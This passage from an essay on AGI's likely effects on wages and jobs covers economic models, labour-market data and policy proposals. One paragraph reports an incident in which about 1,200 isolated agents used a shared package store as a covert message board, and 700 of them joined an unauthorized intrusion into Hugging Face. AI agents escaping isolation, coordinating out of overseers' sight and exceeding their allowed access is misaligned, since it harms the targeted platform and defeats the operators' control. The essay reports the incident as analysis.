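| The mean on each ability | 4.43 and 4.43 | 0.78 | About 1.06 |

Eight of the 14 people in this economy can barely code and eight can barely write, so the median for each skill is 1. An AI with median skills would cost firms more than its output was worth. The mean for each skill is 4.43, but nobody is that good at both. An AI with mean skills would cut specialist wages by about three-quarters, even though it would count as a minimal AGI under the paper's first definition.

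For the general model, Imas and colleagues use a second definition, under which an AI is a minimal AGI if its abilities match the average abilities of some mix of people. An AI with the same abilities as a coordinator would qualify, even though its competence is only 1.

Taken literally, the second definition even excludes the AI in the paper's own example. A group of these people that averaged 1.69 at both coding and writing would be mostly coordinators and would average 0.93 at coordination. The AI scores 0.78, so no mix of the 14 people has the same abilities. This doesn't affect the wage calculations, but it shows that the term is still unsettled, even within one paper that Legg co-wrote.

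### Beyond minimal AGI

Imas and colleagues define three further regimes. A supercompetent AI beats every human at every task but does not coordinate well enough for firms to keep producing more per worker as they grow. A supercooperative AI's coordination is above 1, so larger firms always produce more per worker, but it does not beat the best human at every task. In their model, an ASI beats every human at every task, has coordination above 1, and coordinates better than any human.

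| Regime | AI task skills | AI coordination | Specialist wage | Coordinator wage | People employed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 (outside income) | About 13 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 (outside income) | 12 |

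With supercompetent AI, the coordinators earn more than the specialists, although they are the worst at both tasks. A coordinator's own coding and writing are worth only about 0.08 of an AI copy, but their coordination adds another 0.39 by making a whole team of very capable copies more productive. The specialists can no longer compete in the deep market, so they move to the niche market.

Better coordination has the opposite effect on the coordinators, because AI can then work without them. It also raises the best size for an all-AI firm, from seven copies at a coordination of 0.78 to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Over the same range, average AI skills yield at most 9.7 units per copy, only about twice as many as a minimal AGI produces.

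Above 1, there is no best firm size and no limit on output per copy, so one giant AI firm takes over the deep market. Imas and colleagues prove that in their general model, nearly all output becomes concentrated in this way as the market grows. They say regulation, rival AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent this in practice.

The table is a poor guide to which improvement harms workers more, because the supercooperative AI is far above the threshold while the ASI is just past it. In the ASI row, specialists earn 0.27, barely more than their outside income of 0.25, so a little more progress could make them leave too.

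### Gradual and sudden job losses

To study how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise the outside income from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. They then improve the AI in two ways.

In the first case, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. People and AI already work together in one firm that serves the niche market. The firm employs the equivalent of 4.6 specialists at the start, 2.4 when the AI's skills reach 3.15, and none at about 3.3. Wages stay at 1 throughout.

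In the second case, the AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. All 12 specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches 0.852, when all-AI firms become cheaper than human firms and specialist employment drops to zero. An improvement too small to show up on a benchmark could therefore eliminate every specialist's job.

Whether people lose their jobs gradually or all at once depends on whether people and AI gain from working in the same firm. If a mixed team does better than either group alone, firms can cut human jobs gradually. If mixing makes a team less productive, people and AI work in separate firms, and the human firms fail together once AI becomes cheaper.

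The second case is so abrupt partly because the specialists are equally productive and have the same outside income. If their outside incomes ranged from 0.9 to 1.1, they would leave at different coordination levels, from roughly 0.82 to 0.89. That would still be a rapid change if AI were improving quickly, but it would give people some warning. Real workers differ much more, so a whole economy is unlikely to change all at once, though a single occupation with similar workers and firms could.

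### How well AI agents work together

Several studies that Imas and colleagues cite found that AI agents are bad at teamwork. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) found that teams of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks. Agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work, or did not check results properly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Uncoordinated groups also amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times.

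Kim and colleagues' result is the more useful of the two because it shows the effect of adding agents. A team that fails on most tasks may still do better than a single agent. Both studies date from 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that their percentages probably no longer apply to the best systems.

Newer evidence suggests that coordination between agents still lags. In experiments that Ord published in 2026, output grew with the number of agents raised to a power of between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produced about three to five times as much. Imas and colleagues add that this understates the value of AI teams because it leaves out how much faster they finish. OpenAI's Noam Brown told Patel in September that coordination between agents deserved less than 10% of the credit for recent breakthroughs. He said agents trained together easily end up working independently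 instead of dividing up the work.

Ord's exponent plays the same role as k in the model when firms are large. At 0.48, an AI with average task skills would be too expensive to affect wages, and at 0.68 it would lower the specialist wage to about 3.4. But the values of 0.75 and 0.97 for humans are invented. Without measuring human teams on the same tasks, we can't tell whether today's agents coordinate worse than people.

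A security incident in July 2026 is harder to interpret. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation on cybersecurity tests, but they found a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination because the agents acted on false beliefs about their tests and neglected their assigned tasks. It was certainly a failure for their employer, but 700 agents joining in one operation is also a sign that large groups of agents can organize themselves, which is a separate reason to worry.

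Researchers are also trying to improve how agents coordinate by changing the rules they work under. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute, and gradually take on specialized roles. The researchers used it for mathematics, finance, scientific research and hardware design. If such methods work well, AI teams could become much better even if the underlying model doesn't improve.

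新智元 reports that Sol Messing, who works on evaluation at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the best models can't keep learning on the job. Legg's everyday definition requires roughly that ability. An AI that met the definition might therefore coordinate better than the one in the 14-person example, and its effect on wages would then be larger.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Imas and colleagues state repeatedly that their scenarios are not forecasts. The example of the 14-person economy shows that wages could fall while everyone keeps their job. Nobody measured the skills, prices or costs in it, so it isn't evidence that real wages will fall by 30%.

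**Compute cost.** With minimal AGI, wages are proportional to the cost of a copy. If the cost halved, specialists would earn 1.45 and coordinators 0.65. If the cost rose above about 1.48, an all-AI firm could no longer break even at the original price of 0.3. The model keeps the cost fixed however many copies firms rent. In reality, a rush to rent a new minimal AGI would probably make compute more expensive and protect wages for a while.

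**Outside income.** One reason nobody stops working under minimal AGI is that people could get only 0.25 elsewhere. If they could get 1.40, the coordinators would leave when their wage fell to 1.30. The sudden loss of jobs in the second displacement case also depends on outside income. With an outside income of 0.25, human firms could undercut all-AI firms at any AI coordination below 1.

In the model, wages fall only if people's work was scarce beforehand. If the 14 people could sell only to the niche market, their output would already have driven the price down to about 0.05 or less, and minimal AGI, at 0.20 a unit, could not compete with them. The model therefore suggests that well-paid specialists with more work than they can handle are more exposed than people whose wages are already low.

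**The model includes only one kind of AI.** Human teams do well in the model because people have different strengths, while every copy of the AI has the same ones. But real firms can rent different AI models or train copies for different jobs. Suppose a firm in the model could rent one AI with the skills of a coder and another with the skills of a writer, both with a coordination of 0.78 and a cost of 1. Each would have a competence of 1.8 working alone. Together they would reach 5, as people do, and specialist wages would fall to about 0.94. Assuming one kind of AI seems to be the most serious weakness of the minimal AGI result, because AI companies already sell many different models.

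Every firm in the model breaks even. This includes the single giant that supplies the deep market under supercooperative AI, because a rival could replace it if it charged too much. A real company in that position might own the best model and most of the data centres, and could charge far more than its costs. Consumers would then gain less than the model implies.

The model's central mechanism is more robust than its numerical results. If firms can use AI to cheaply do something that only a few people could do before, those people lose some bargaining power, even if they still do it better than the AI. How much they lose depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

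### Wages in the long run

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with AGI and ever more computing power. Its results are even starker for labour than the previous model's, but more reassuring for wages. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The AGI in his model can do all economically valuable work, including physical and social work, if it has enough compute, which is a much higher bar than minimal AGI.

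Restrepo calls work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, bottleneck work. He calls the rest, such as hospitality or live performance, supplementary. He proves that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would limit growth. People may still do some supplementary work without AI, but their wages can't exceed the cost of automating it.

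If all work is bottleneck work, total output Y in the long run is

Y = A · (Q + Σ CEU(s) · H(s))

Q is the economy's compute and A is the output from one more unit of it. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the compute an AI needs to replace one of them. The formula counts people as extra compute, so a person with skill s earns A · CEU(s), the value of the compute their work saves. Since Q grows without limit and the compute equivalent of human labour does not, labour's share of income tends to zero.

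The same principle holds in the 14-person economy, where a specialist who is worth 2.9 AI copies earns 2.9 times the cost of a copy. Labour's share also collapses, because AI output grows with the market while the number of people stays the same. In a deep market 1,000 times the size of the niche market, all 14 people would still have work, but they would earn about 37 out of total sales of about 13,000, or 0.3%.

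However, Restrepo also proves that total wages are never lower after AGI than before it, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. This is compatible with a 30% wage cut because the two papers measure wages differently. Restrepo measures them by how much of the economy's output they can buy, while Imas and colleagues use units in which an AI copy always costs 1. In those units, the 14 people's total wages fall from 54.6 to 37.4. But the price of what they make falls by a third, so their wages can buy 185.1 units of it, up from 182.0.

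In Restrepo's proof, this total can't fall because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. In the example, the 14 people could go back to their two teams of seven and make 182 units, so in an efficient economy they must be able to earn at least that much together.

His guarantee covers workers as a group, so individuals can still lose. A coordinator's purchasing power falls from 8.0 units to 6.4, while a specialist's rises slightly. The argument also fails if production needs another scarce resource, such as land or energy, because the zone without AGI would have to compete for it. People also spend their wages on things that AI doesn't make cheaper, so a coder whose pay fell by 30% while the rent stayed the same would reasonably feel poorer.

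In both models, the path can be smooth or abrupt, though for different reasons. In Restrepo's model, if compute is the limiting factor, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and each new algorithm lets AI take over a task at once, some workers' wages drop suddenly. The risk is greatest when AI masters the last task that only those workers could do, because they have nothing else to move to and lose their whole scarcity premium.

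Labour's share would probably take much longer to vanish than minimal AGI will take to arrive. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. If an AI needs as much compute as a brain to replace a person, eight billion people are equivalent to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 operations per second. The world's compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and eight-million-fold before computers supplied half of the combined total. By his figures, compute grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2025, and at that pace it would need another 30 to 40 years. Faster investment would shorten that time, as would AI that needs less compute than a brain to do the same work.

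## What labour-market data show so far

In the model by Imas, Koh and Legg, a minimal AGI lowers specialists' wages before it puts anyone out of work. Legg thought minimal AGI had not arrived by late 2026, but generative AI might already have affected jobs, since people had been using it at work for about four years. Researchers have found little sign of an effect on total employment. The clearest change is that employers hire fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, but it is uncertain how much of the decline AI caused.

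US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is low, but hiring had stalled. The unemployment rate can understate a hiring problem, since graduates who stay at university because nobody is recruiting do not count as unemployed.

### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) measured the largest effect. It used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could automate their tasks.

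Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). More experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

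The 19% figure probably overstates job losses. Some young people who could not get an exposed job presumably took a less exposed one, which widens the gap by adding to employment in the less exposed group. Total employment at this age fell by only 1.9%. If AI only moved young people between occupations, and both groups would otherwise have shrunk by 1.9%, AI would have reduced employment in the exposed jobs by about 9% without changing total youth employment.

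Even the full gap would be hard to see in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. A 21-percentage-point shortfall in that group is at most 1.2% of all employment in the sample.

The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did for the least exposed jobs. This is bad for people looking for a first job, but those who already have one hardly notice it.

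Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude, which separate automation, where the AI does a task for the user, from uses that complement the user's own work. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, each standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with a fall in employment of about 10%. Complementary use was not associated with a fall in this group, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with a gain of about 2%. This is some of the better evidence that AI is part of the cause, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern.

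### How much of the gap AI explains

Occupations more exposed to AI also differ from the rest in many ways. For example, they employ more graduates, and more of their work can be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted their comparison for several of these differences. The estimates below compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

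| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic damaged graduates' education or the market for their skills, the adjustment for education rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. The data can't show which explanation is right.

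The timing of the decline is also hard to explain. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and was back at its earlier level by November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It then fell about 17 more points. If the decline had only been the end of the pandemic boom, it would have stopped at the earlier level, so something else must have kept it going. But the relative decline was about 0.4 points a month both before and after ChatGPT's release, with no obvious break.

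The gap also did not widen faster over a year in which AI became much more capable. It grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, or nearly 0.4 points a month, compared with almost 0.5 before that. In June, Fortune (2026) described the growth as steady, at roughly half a point a month. Either employers were slow to act on AI's improvement, or a good part of the gap has other causes.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. For 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths is 2.2 points in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error, and 13.2 points in the ADP sample. ADP's clients in the sample tend to be large firms and have more workers in exposed occupations, so smaller employers may have hired some of the young people the large ones did not.

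Exposure measures what AI could do, so an occupation can have a high rating even if few of its employers use AI. The Claude data come closer to measuring actual use, but they record the type of task, not the user's job. A shop owner who asks Claude to repair a website adds to the count for web developers. Developers may lose work this way, but the count is weak evidence of how their employers use AI. Brookings says several prominent studies of this kind analyse how employment trends correlate with exposure or use, and the Stanford researchers call their own results descriptive.

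### France and Canada

In *Generative AI*, which the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France. Young people's hires on permanent contracts had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI could most easily do or assist with the tasks. The analysis covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

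Contract terminations fell too, which helps explain how hiring could drop without a visible fall in the number of employees. Firms that reported intensive use of AI did not have significantly different total employment from other firms. This comparison could miss an effect, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. If growing firms adopt AI first, their growth could hide the jobs it replaces. Firms using AI could also take customers from competitors, whose job losses would then make employment at the AI users look better by comparison.

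*Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. Like the American data, this figure is hard to interpret because the jobs that people can most easily do from home are also the easiest to automate. Employers might be hiring fewer juniors because AI does their work or because remote teams find it harder to train them.

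Statistics Canada was more sceptical. In labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026, it found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives the following hiring rates.

| Jobs | Six months before November 2022 | Six months before August 2026 |
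| --- | --- | --- |
| Low exposure, workers aged 15–29 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| More vulnerable to AI substitution, workers aged 15–29 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Coding-intensive | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Youth hiring fell by about 18% in jobs with low exposure to AI and by only 6% in vulnerable ones, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were the main cause. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell by 24%, but it had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, told the Canadian Press that firms may have over-hired during the pandemic. He also pointed to US tariffs and large changes in immigration and population.

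Differences in the age groups studied could help reconcile the Canadian and American results. Statistics Canada's youngest group runs from 15 to 29, while the American gap is concentrated at ages 22 to 25 and is much smaller by the late twenties. Many people under 20 work in shops and restaurants, where language models can do little of the work. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that Canada's weak youth labour market hit teenagers hardest, with unemployment above 20% among 15- to 19-year-olds by mid-2026. A bad market for teenagers could lower hiring in jobs with little exposure to AI and hide a smaller effect of AI on new graduates.

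The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in jobs highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, while people have lost or left both kinds of job at about the same rate. This agrees with the American and French evidence that any effect comes through hiring. But the comparison starts in 2019, so it includes the pandemic and nearly three years before ChatGPT's release.

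### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. US employers typically lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month, so even if all the AI-attributed layoffs were in the United States, they would be less than 1% of the total.

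According to the French Treasury (DG Trésor) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information technology. DG Trésor also warns that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. Companies choose which reason to give, and adopting AI sounds better to investors than overhiring or falling sales.

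The count could also be too low. It leaves out companies that stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off, and the American and French studies both suggest that employers have adjusted mainly in this way. It also leaves out freelancers who lose clients to AI. Goldman saw signs of AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

AI has also created work. Goldman estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. This is larger than the number of layoffs attributed to AI, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the number of extra people employed at a given time and the second is a total of layoffs over three and a half years. The new construction jobs are also unlikely to go to people such as laid-off graphic designers.

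### Wages and labour's share of income

So far, employment seems to have changed before pay, the reverse of the wage prediction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found large differences in young workers' employment but little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure.

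Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares. These are largest in many of the best-paid and most exposed occupations, and employers can cut them without cutting salaries. Employers also rarely reduce salaries outright, so if someone's work becomes less valuable, their pay may take years to reflect it. In the 14-person economy, by contrast, wages adjust immediately.

More fundamentally, these data can't test the prediction because in the model either wages or employment can fall first, depending on what people could earn elsewhere, which nobody has measured. Young Americans may prefer another occupation to a low-paid version of the job they trained for, which would make employment fall first. The model also has no career ladder, so it makes no separate prediction for beginners.

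A fair test would need a minimal AGI in wide use and data on workers' total pay. Freelance rates might change first, because clients and freelancers set a new price for each project.

Labour's share of national income falls if pay grows more slowly than productivity. BNP Paribas estimates that US private-sector productivity per head grew 2.2% a year from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, double the historical trend. If pay per worker had grown at only that trend rate of 1.1% a year, a labour share of 60% would have fallen to about 58% in three years.

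A fall of that size would be hard to attribute to AI, because the official US labour share, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, was already declining in the early 2000s, long before generative AI, and also moves with the business cycle. Economists also disagree about how much AI contributes to productivity. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's models give far lower estimates than Brynjolfsson's, according to Fortune.

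### Why large gains in ability may not show in the totals

Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, which ran from late February to early April 2026. About two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Only 31% of those users, or about one firm in five overall, had already seen productivity gains.

Firms' expectations about AI and employment are mixed. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But in May, the Banque de France (2026) reported that, in a euro-area survey, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. Both findings can be true if the firms that use AI most were already growing.

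Heavy use of AI can raise activity much more than it raises finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and users have limited time for new software.

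A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 if s is about 36%. Under the same assumptions, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only about 56%. The true share isn't known, but the example suggests why better coding models alone may raise output only a little until AI can also take over reviewing and testing.

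Partial success also leaves people with work to do. When an agent completes about 40% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to a professional standard, someone still has to find the ones it got wrong.

AI's effect on both output and jobs may appear first in programming. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), at the French statistics office Insee, reported a downturn in programming employment over the previous two years in France and the United States, while the industry's value added was rising. The downturn seemed to affect mostly young entrants. Rising output with fewer workers would be expected if AI made programmers more productive, but an industry that had over-hired would look similar for a while.

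These trends are an unreliable guide to what would happen after minimal AGI arrived. Experienced workers may have been safer so far because much of their skill comes from practice and is hard for current AI to replace. An AI that met Legg's definition could also learn on the job, so that advantage might shrink. Stable employment in 2026 could be followed by sudden job losses, as in one version of the 14-person economy, or by a much milder outcome in which AI continues to affect mainly new recruits.

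## The DeepMind Institute debate on AGI and jobs

A DeepMind Institute debate on AGI and jobs followed Legg's posts, but the institute had been publishing on the economy since September, and the debate may have had nothing to do with his forecast. I found no record of its date, speakers, motion or any vote, so this section uses the institute's essays, related research and outside critics instead. Employment data up to 2026 can't show what minimal AGI would do to work, so people who disagree about it have to rely on economic reasoning and on studies of people who already live without jobs.

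Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes the institute as a forum for researchers inside and outside Google that aims to make complex academic work accessible to the public. Its first essays covered economic policy, monitoring AI models' reasoning, testing frontier models, and utopianism. According to Constantin, the launch essay said that contributors "will not always agree". The institute describes its essays as conversation starters that express their authors' ideas, not Google's official view.

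This rule lets economists at Google DeepMind recommend taxes that Google might oppose, but it doesn't make them independent. Julian Jacobs, who co-wrote the institute's economic policy essay with Imas, also works for Google DeepMind.

### Whether people would still have work

Economists have an old argument that people would keep working even if AI did everything better. It rests on an idea from trade theory called comparative advantage, which means giving up less than others do to perform a task. The compute that runs AI is limited, so an hour of it used for one task can't be used for another. It is therefore more productive to use AI where its lead is largest and leave the other tasks to people.

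Suppose one copy of an AI can write 100 reports or teach 20 lessons a day, while a person can write two reports or teach two lessons. The AI gives up five reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. The person should therefore teach, even though the AI teaches ten times as fast.

Comparative advantage guarantees the person something useful to do, but not a living wage. If a copy costs $1,000 a day to run, an AI lesson costs $50 and the person can earn up to $100 a day. If the copy costs $10 a day, an AI lesson costs 50 cents and the person can earn at most $1. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases. In Restrepo's model, wages similarly can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace the worker.

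Workers may not be able to earn even the dollar. On Patel's podcast, Imas and the economist Phil Trammell discussed how hard it would be to integrate human employees into a machine economy. A firm won't hire someone whose work saves it $1 a day if it has to spend $5 a day on checking, scheduling and insurance for them.

These are mostly worries about what comes after minimal AGI, which need not beat specialists at their own jobs.

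Imas and Trammell also discussed with Patel why demand is unlikely to collapse, despite the common fear that people who lost their jobs would stop spending and leave firms with nobody to sell to. The usual explanation is that the income would still exist but go to the owners of capital, who would spend or invest it. That would keep up total demand, but the owners may want more data centres and land, which would provide little work for people such as laid-off accountants.

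### Paying for a human

Imas expects much human work to move to what he calls "the relational sector", where customers value a service partly because a person provides it. Examples include care, teaching, hospitality and live performance. He argues, roughly, that AI makes most goods cheap, so people can spend more of their money on what remains scarce. That includes a person's attention, which no machine can supply, however capable it is.

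I think this is the best argument that human work will last, because it removes the limit on wages in the earlier example. A parent who insists on a human teacher won't switch to a 50-cent AI lesson.

But human services would have to be a large sector to maintain workers' incomes. If AI does everything else and 15% of all spending goes to human services, workers receive at most 15% of total income. If they received 60% before, total income would have to quadruple before they earned as much as they used to. The preference for human service may also weaken, since it may last only while the human service is better. Many bank customers, for example, used to want a clerk and now prefer an app.

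Collier (2026), in *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, largely accepts the prediction but worries about the society it implies. If jobs depend on relationships, people will get them through relationships too. She points out that before industrialization, people were defined by their place in a dense social world and had little sense that work could be dignified or meaningful in itself. Modern employment at least gives an awkward person a chance to do well by being good at something. A shy but competent programmer might do badly in a relational economy, and a government payment wouldn't fix that.

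### How fast firms would change

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He regards AI as a normal technology, whose effects depend on how quickly people and organizations adapt. He still expects jobs to become radically different, and he makes an exception for a future break from this pattern, such as AI that improves itself. If he is right, minimal AGI could arrive on Legg's schedule and have little effect on employment in 2028.

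*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) focuses on competition between organizations, which suggests a strong reply to Narayanan. Slow adoption protects jobs only while the slow firms keep their customers. A new firm staffed by AI has no old procedures to redesign and no employees to retrain, so it can enter the market as soon as the technology works.

If existing firms automate 10% of their remaining jobs each year, 73% of the jobs are left after three years. If new AI-run firms also take 20% of the remaining work each year, 37% are left.

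Newcomers still need licences, insurance and customers' trust. These would be serious obstacles for a hospital or bank staffed by AI, but minor ones for a translation agency. I therefore expect the speed of job losses to depend heavily on how easily newcomers can enter a trade.

Daron Acemoglu, whose models give low estimates of AI's effect on productivity, raised a different doubt in October 2026. He posted daily questions on X, and the economist Joshua Gans replied to each. Gans (2026) published the collected posts as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu first asked whether the problem was superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He argued that intelligence is general-purpose and well adapted to its environment, and that AI companies may be producing something distorted because they are pursuing impressive capabilities.

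His question was about the dangers of AI and how to regulate it, but it also matters for jobs. If AI systems are impressive yet badly adapted to ordinary workplaces, employers will need people to make up for their faults. But by Legg's definition, a minimal AGI can't have large gaps in ordinary cognition. Acemoglu's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt Legg's date for minimal AGI than to expect its effects to be mild. Still, a system could pass every test of ability and pursue goals its employer never intended, in which case firms would keep people to supervise it.

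### The case for a negative income tax

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies governments could use to manage economic disruption from AI. They consider whether each policy gives people agency and democratic power, how well it protects their welfare, whether it holds up across different scenarios, and how feasible it is.

A research paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* covers 24 labour, welfare and tax policies under conditions ranging from a mild shock to an economy with no human labour. It recommends introducing policies in phases, with a negative income tax as the centrepiece and targeted industrial policy in support.

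A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low and taxes those whose earnings are higher, on a single scale. With a guaranteed income G, a tax rate t and earnings E, a person ends up with

income after tax = G + (1 − t) · E

For example, with a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 40%, the results are as follows.

| Earnings | Received from the state (+) or paid to it (−) | Income after tax |
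| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | +$8,000 | $18,000 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $42,000 | −$4,800 | $37,200 |
| $60,000 | −$12,000 | $48,000 |

People always keep 60 cents of each extra dollar they earn, so nobody loses money by taking a job. If a specialist's pay falls 30%, from $60,000 to $42,000, as in the 14-person economy, their after-tax income falls 22.5%. The scheme makes up part of the loss automatically. Nobody has to prove that AI caused the loss, which is an advantage because employers already give unreliable reasons for layoffs. The scheme also helps people who keep their jobs on lower pay, who usually wouldn't get unemployment benefits.

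A universal basic income of $12,000 with a flat 40% tax on earnings would leave each person with the same amount as the negative income tax. The two differ mainly in administration. Under a basic income, the state sends $12,000 to a person who earns $60,000 and collects $24,000 in tax, whereas under a negative income tax it just collects $12,000.

Paying for either is harder if AI lowers wages. The scheme above raises a net $8,000 a person for schools, hospitals and everything else when average earnings are $50,000. If earnings fall 30%, to $35,000, it raises $2,000, and below $30,000 it pays out more than it collects. If AI also makes many goods cheaper, a smaller guarantee would buy the same amount of them, but it might not buy the same housing.

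Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect this erosion of the tax base as AI reduces labour's share of income. They distinguish the normal return on capital, which is the minimum investors need to fund a project, from rents, which are returns above that minimum. If investors would build a data centre for a 10% return and it earns 25%, a tax on the extra 15 points would not have stopped them. In practice, rents are hard to measure because some of the 25% may compensate investors for the risk that the project would fail. A tax that takes a share of gains without refunding a share of losses would therefore discourage some investment.

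### Testing the policy ranking

The 24-policy paper describes its evaluation as automated and multi-agent, which presumably means that several AI agents assessed the policies. It calls its recommendation a "least regret" strategy. In decision theory, a policy's regret in a given scenario is the gap between its result and that of the best policy for that scenario. A common rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The scores below, out of ten, are invented to illustrate this rule.

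| Policy | Mild disruption | Severe job losses | No paid work left | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 9 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Shared ownership of capital | 3 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

The negative income tax ranks first although it is the best policy in only one of the three scenarios. The rule doesn't use the probability of each scenario, so the ranking would be the same whether Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65% or 5%. This is attractive to a government that distrusts all such forecasts. But a government that gave mild disruption an 80% chance, severe job losses 15% and no paid work 5% would get a higher average score from retraining (7.7) than from the negative income tax (7.05).

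The result also depends on scores that are hard to judge, especially in the extreme scenario where no paid work is left, which we know least about. A negative income tax would then need money from something other than wages. If its score in that scenario is lowered from 5 to 2 for this reason, its largest regret rises to 7 and shared ownership ranks first instead.

Using many AI agents does less to solve this than it may seem. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth only

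n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

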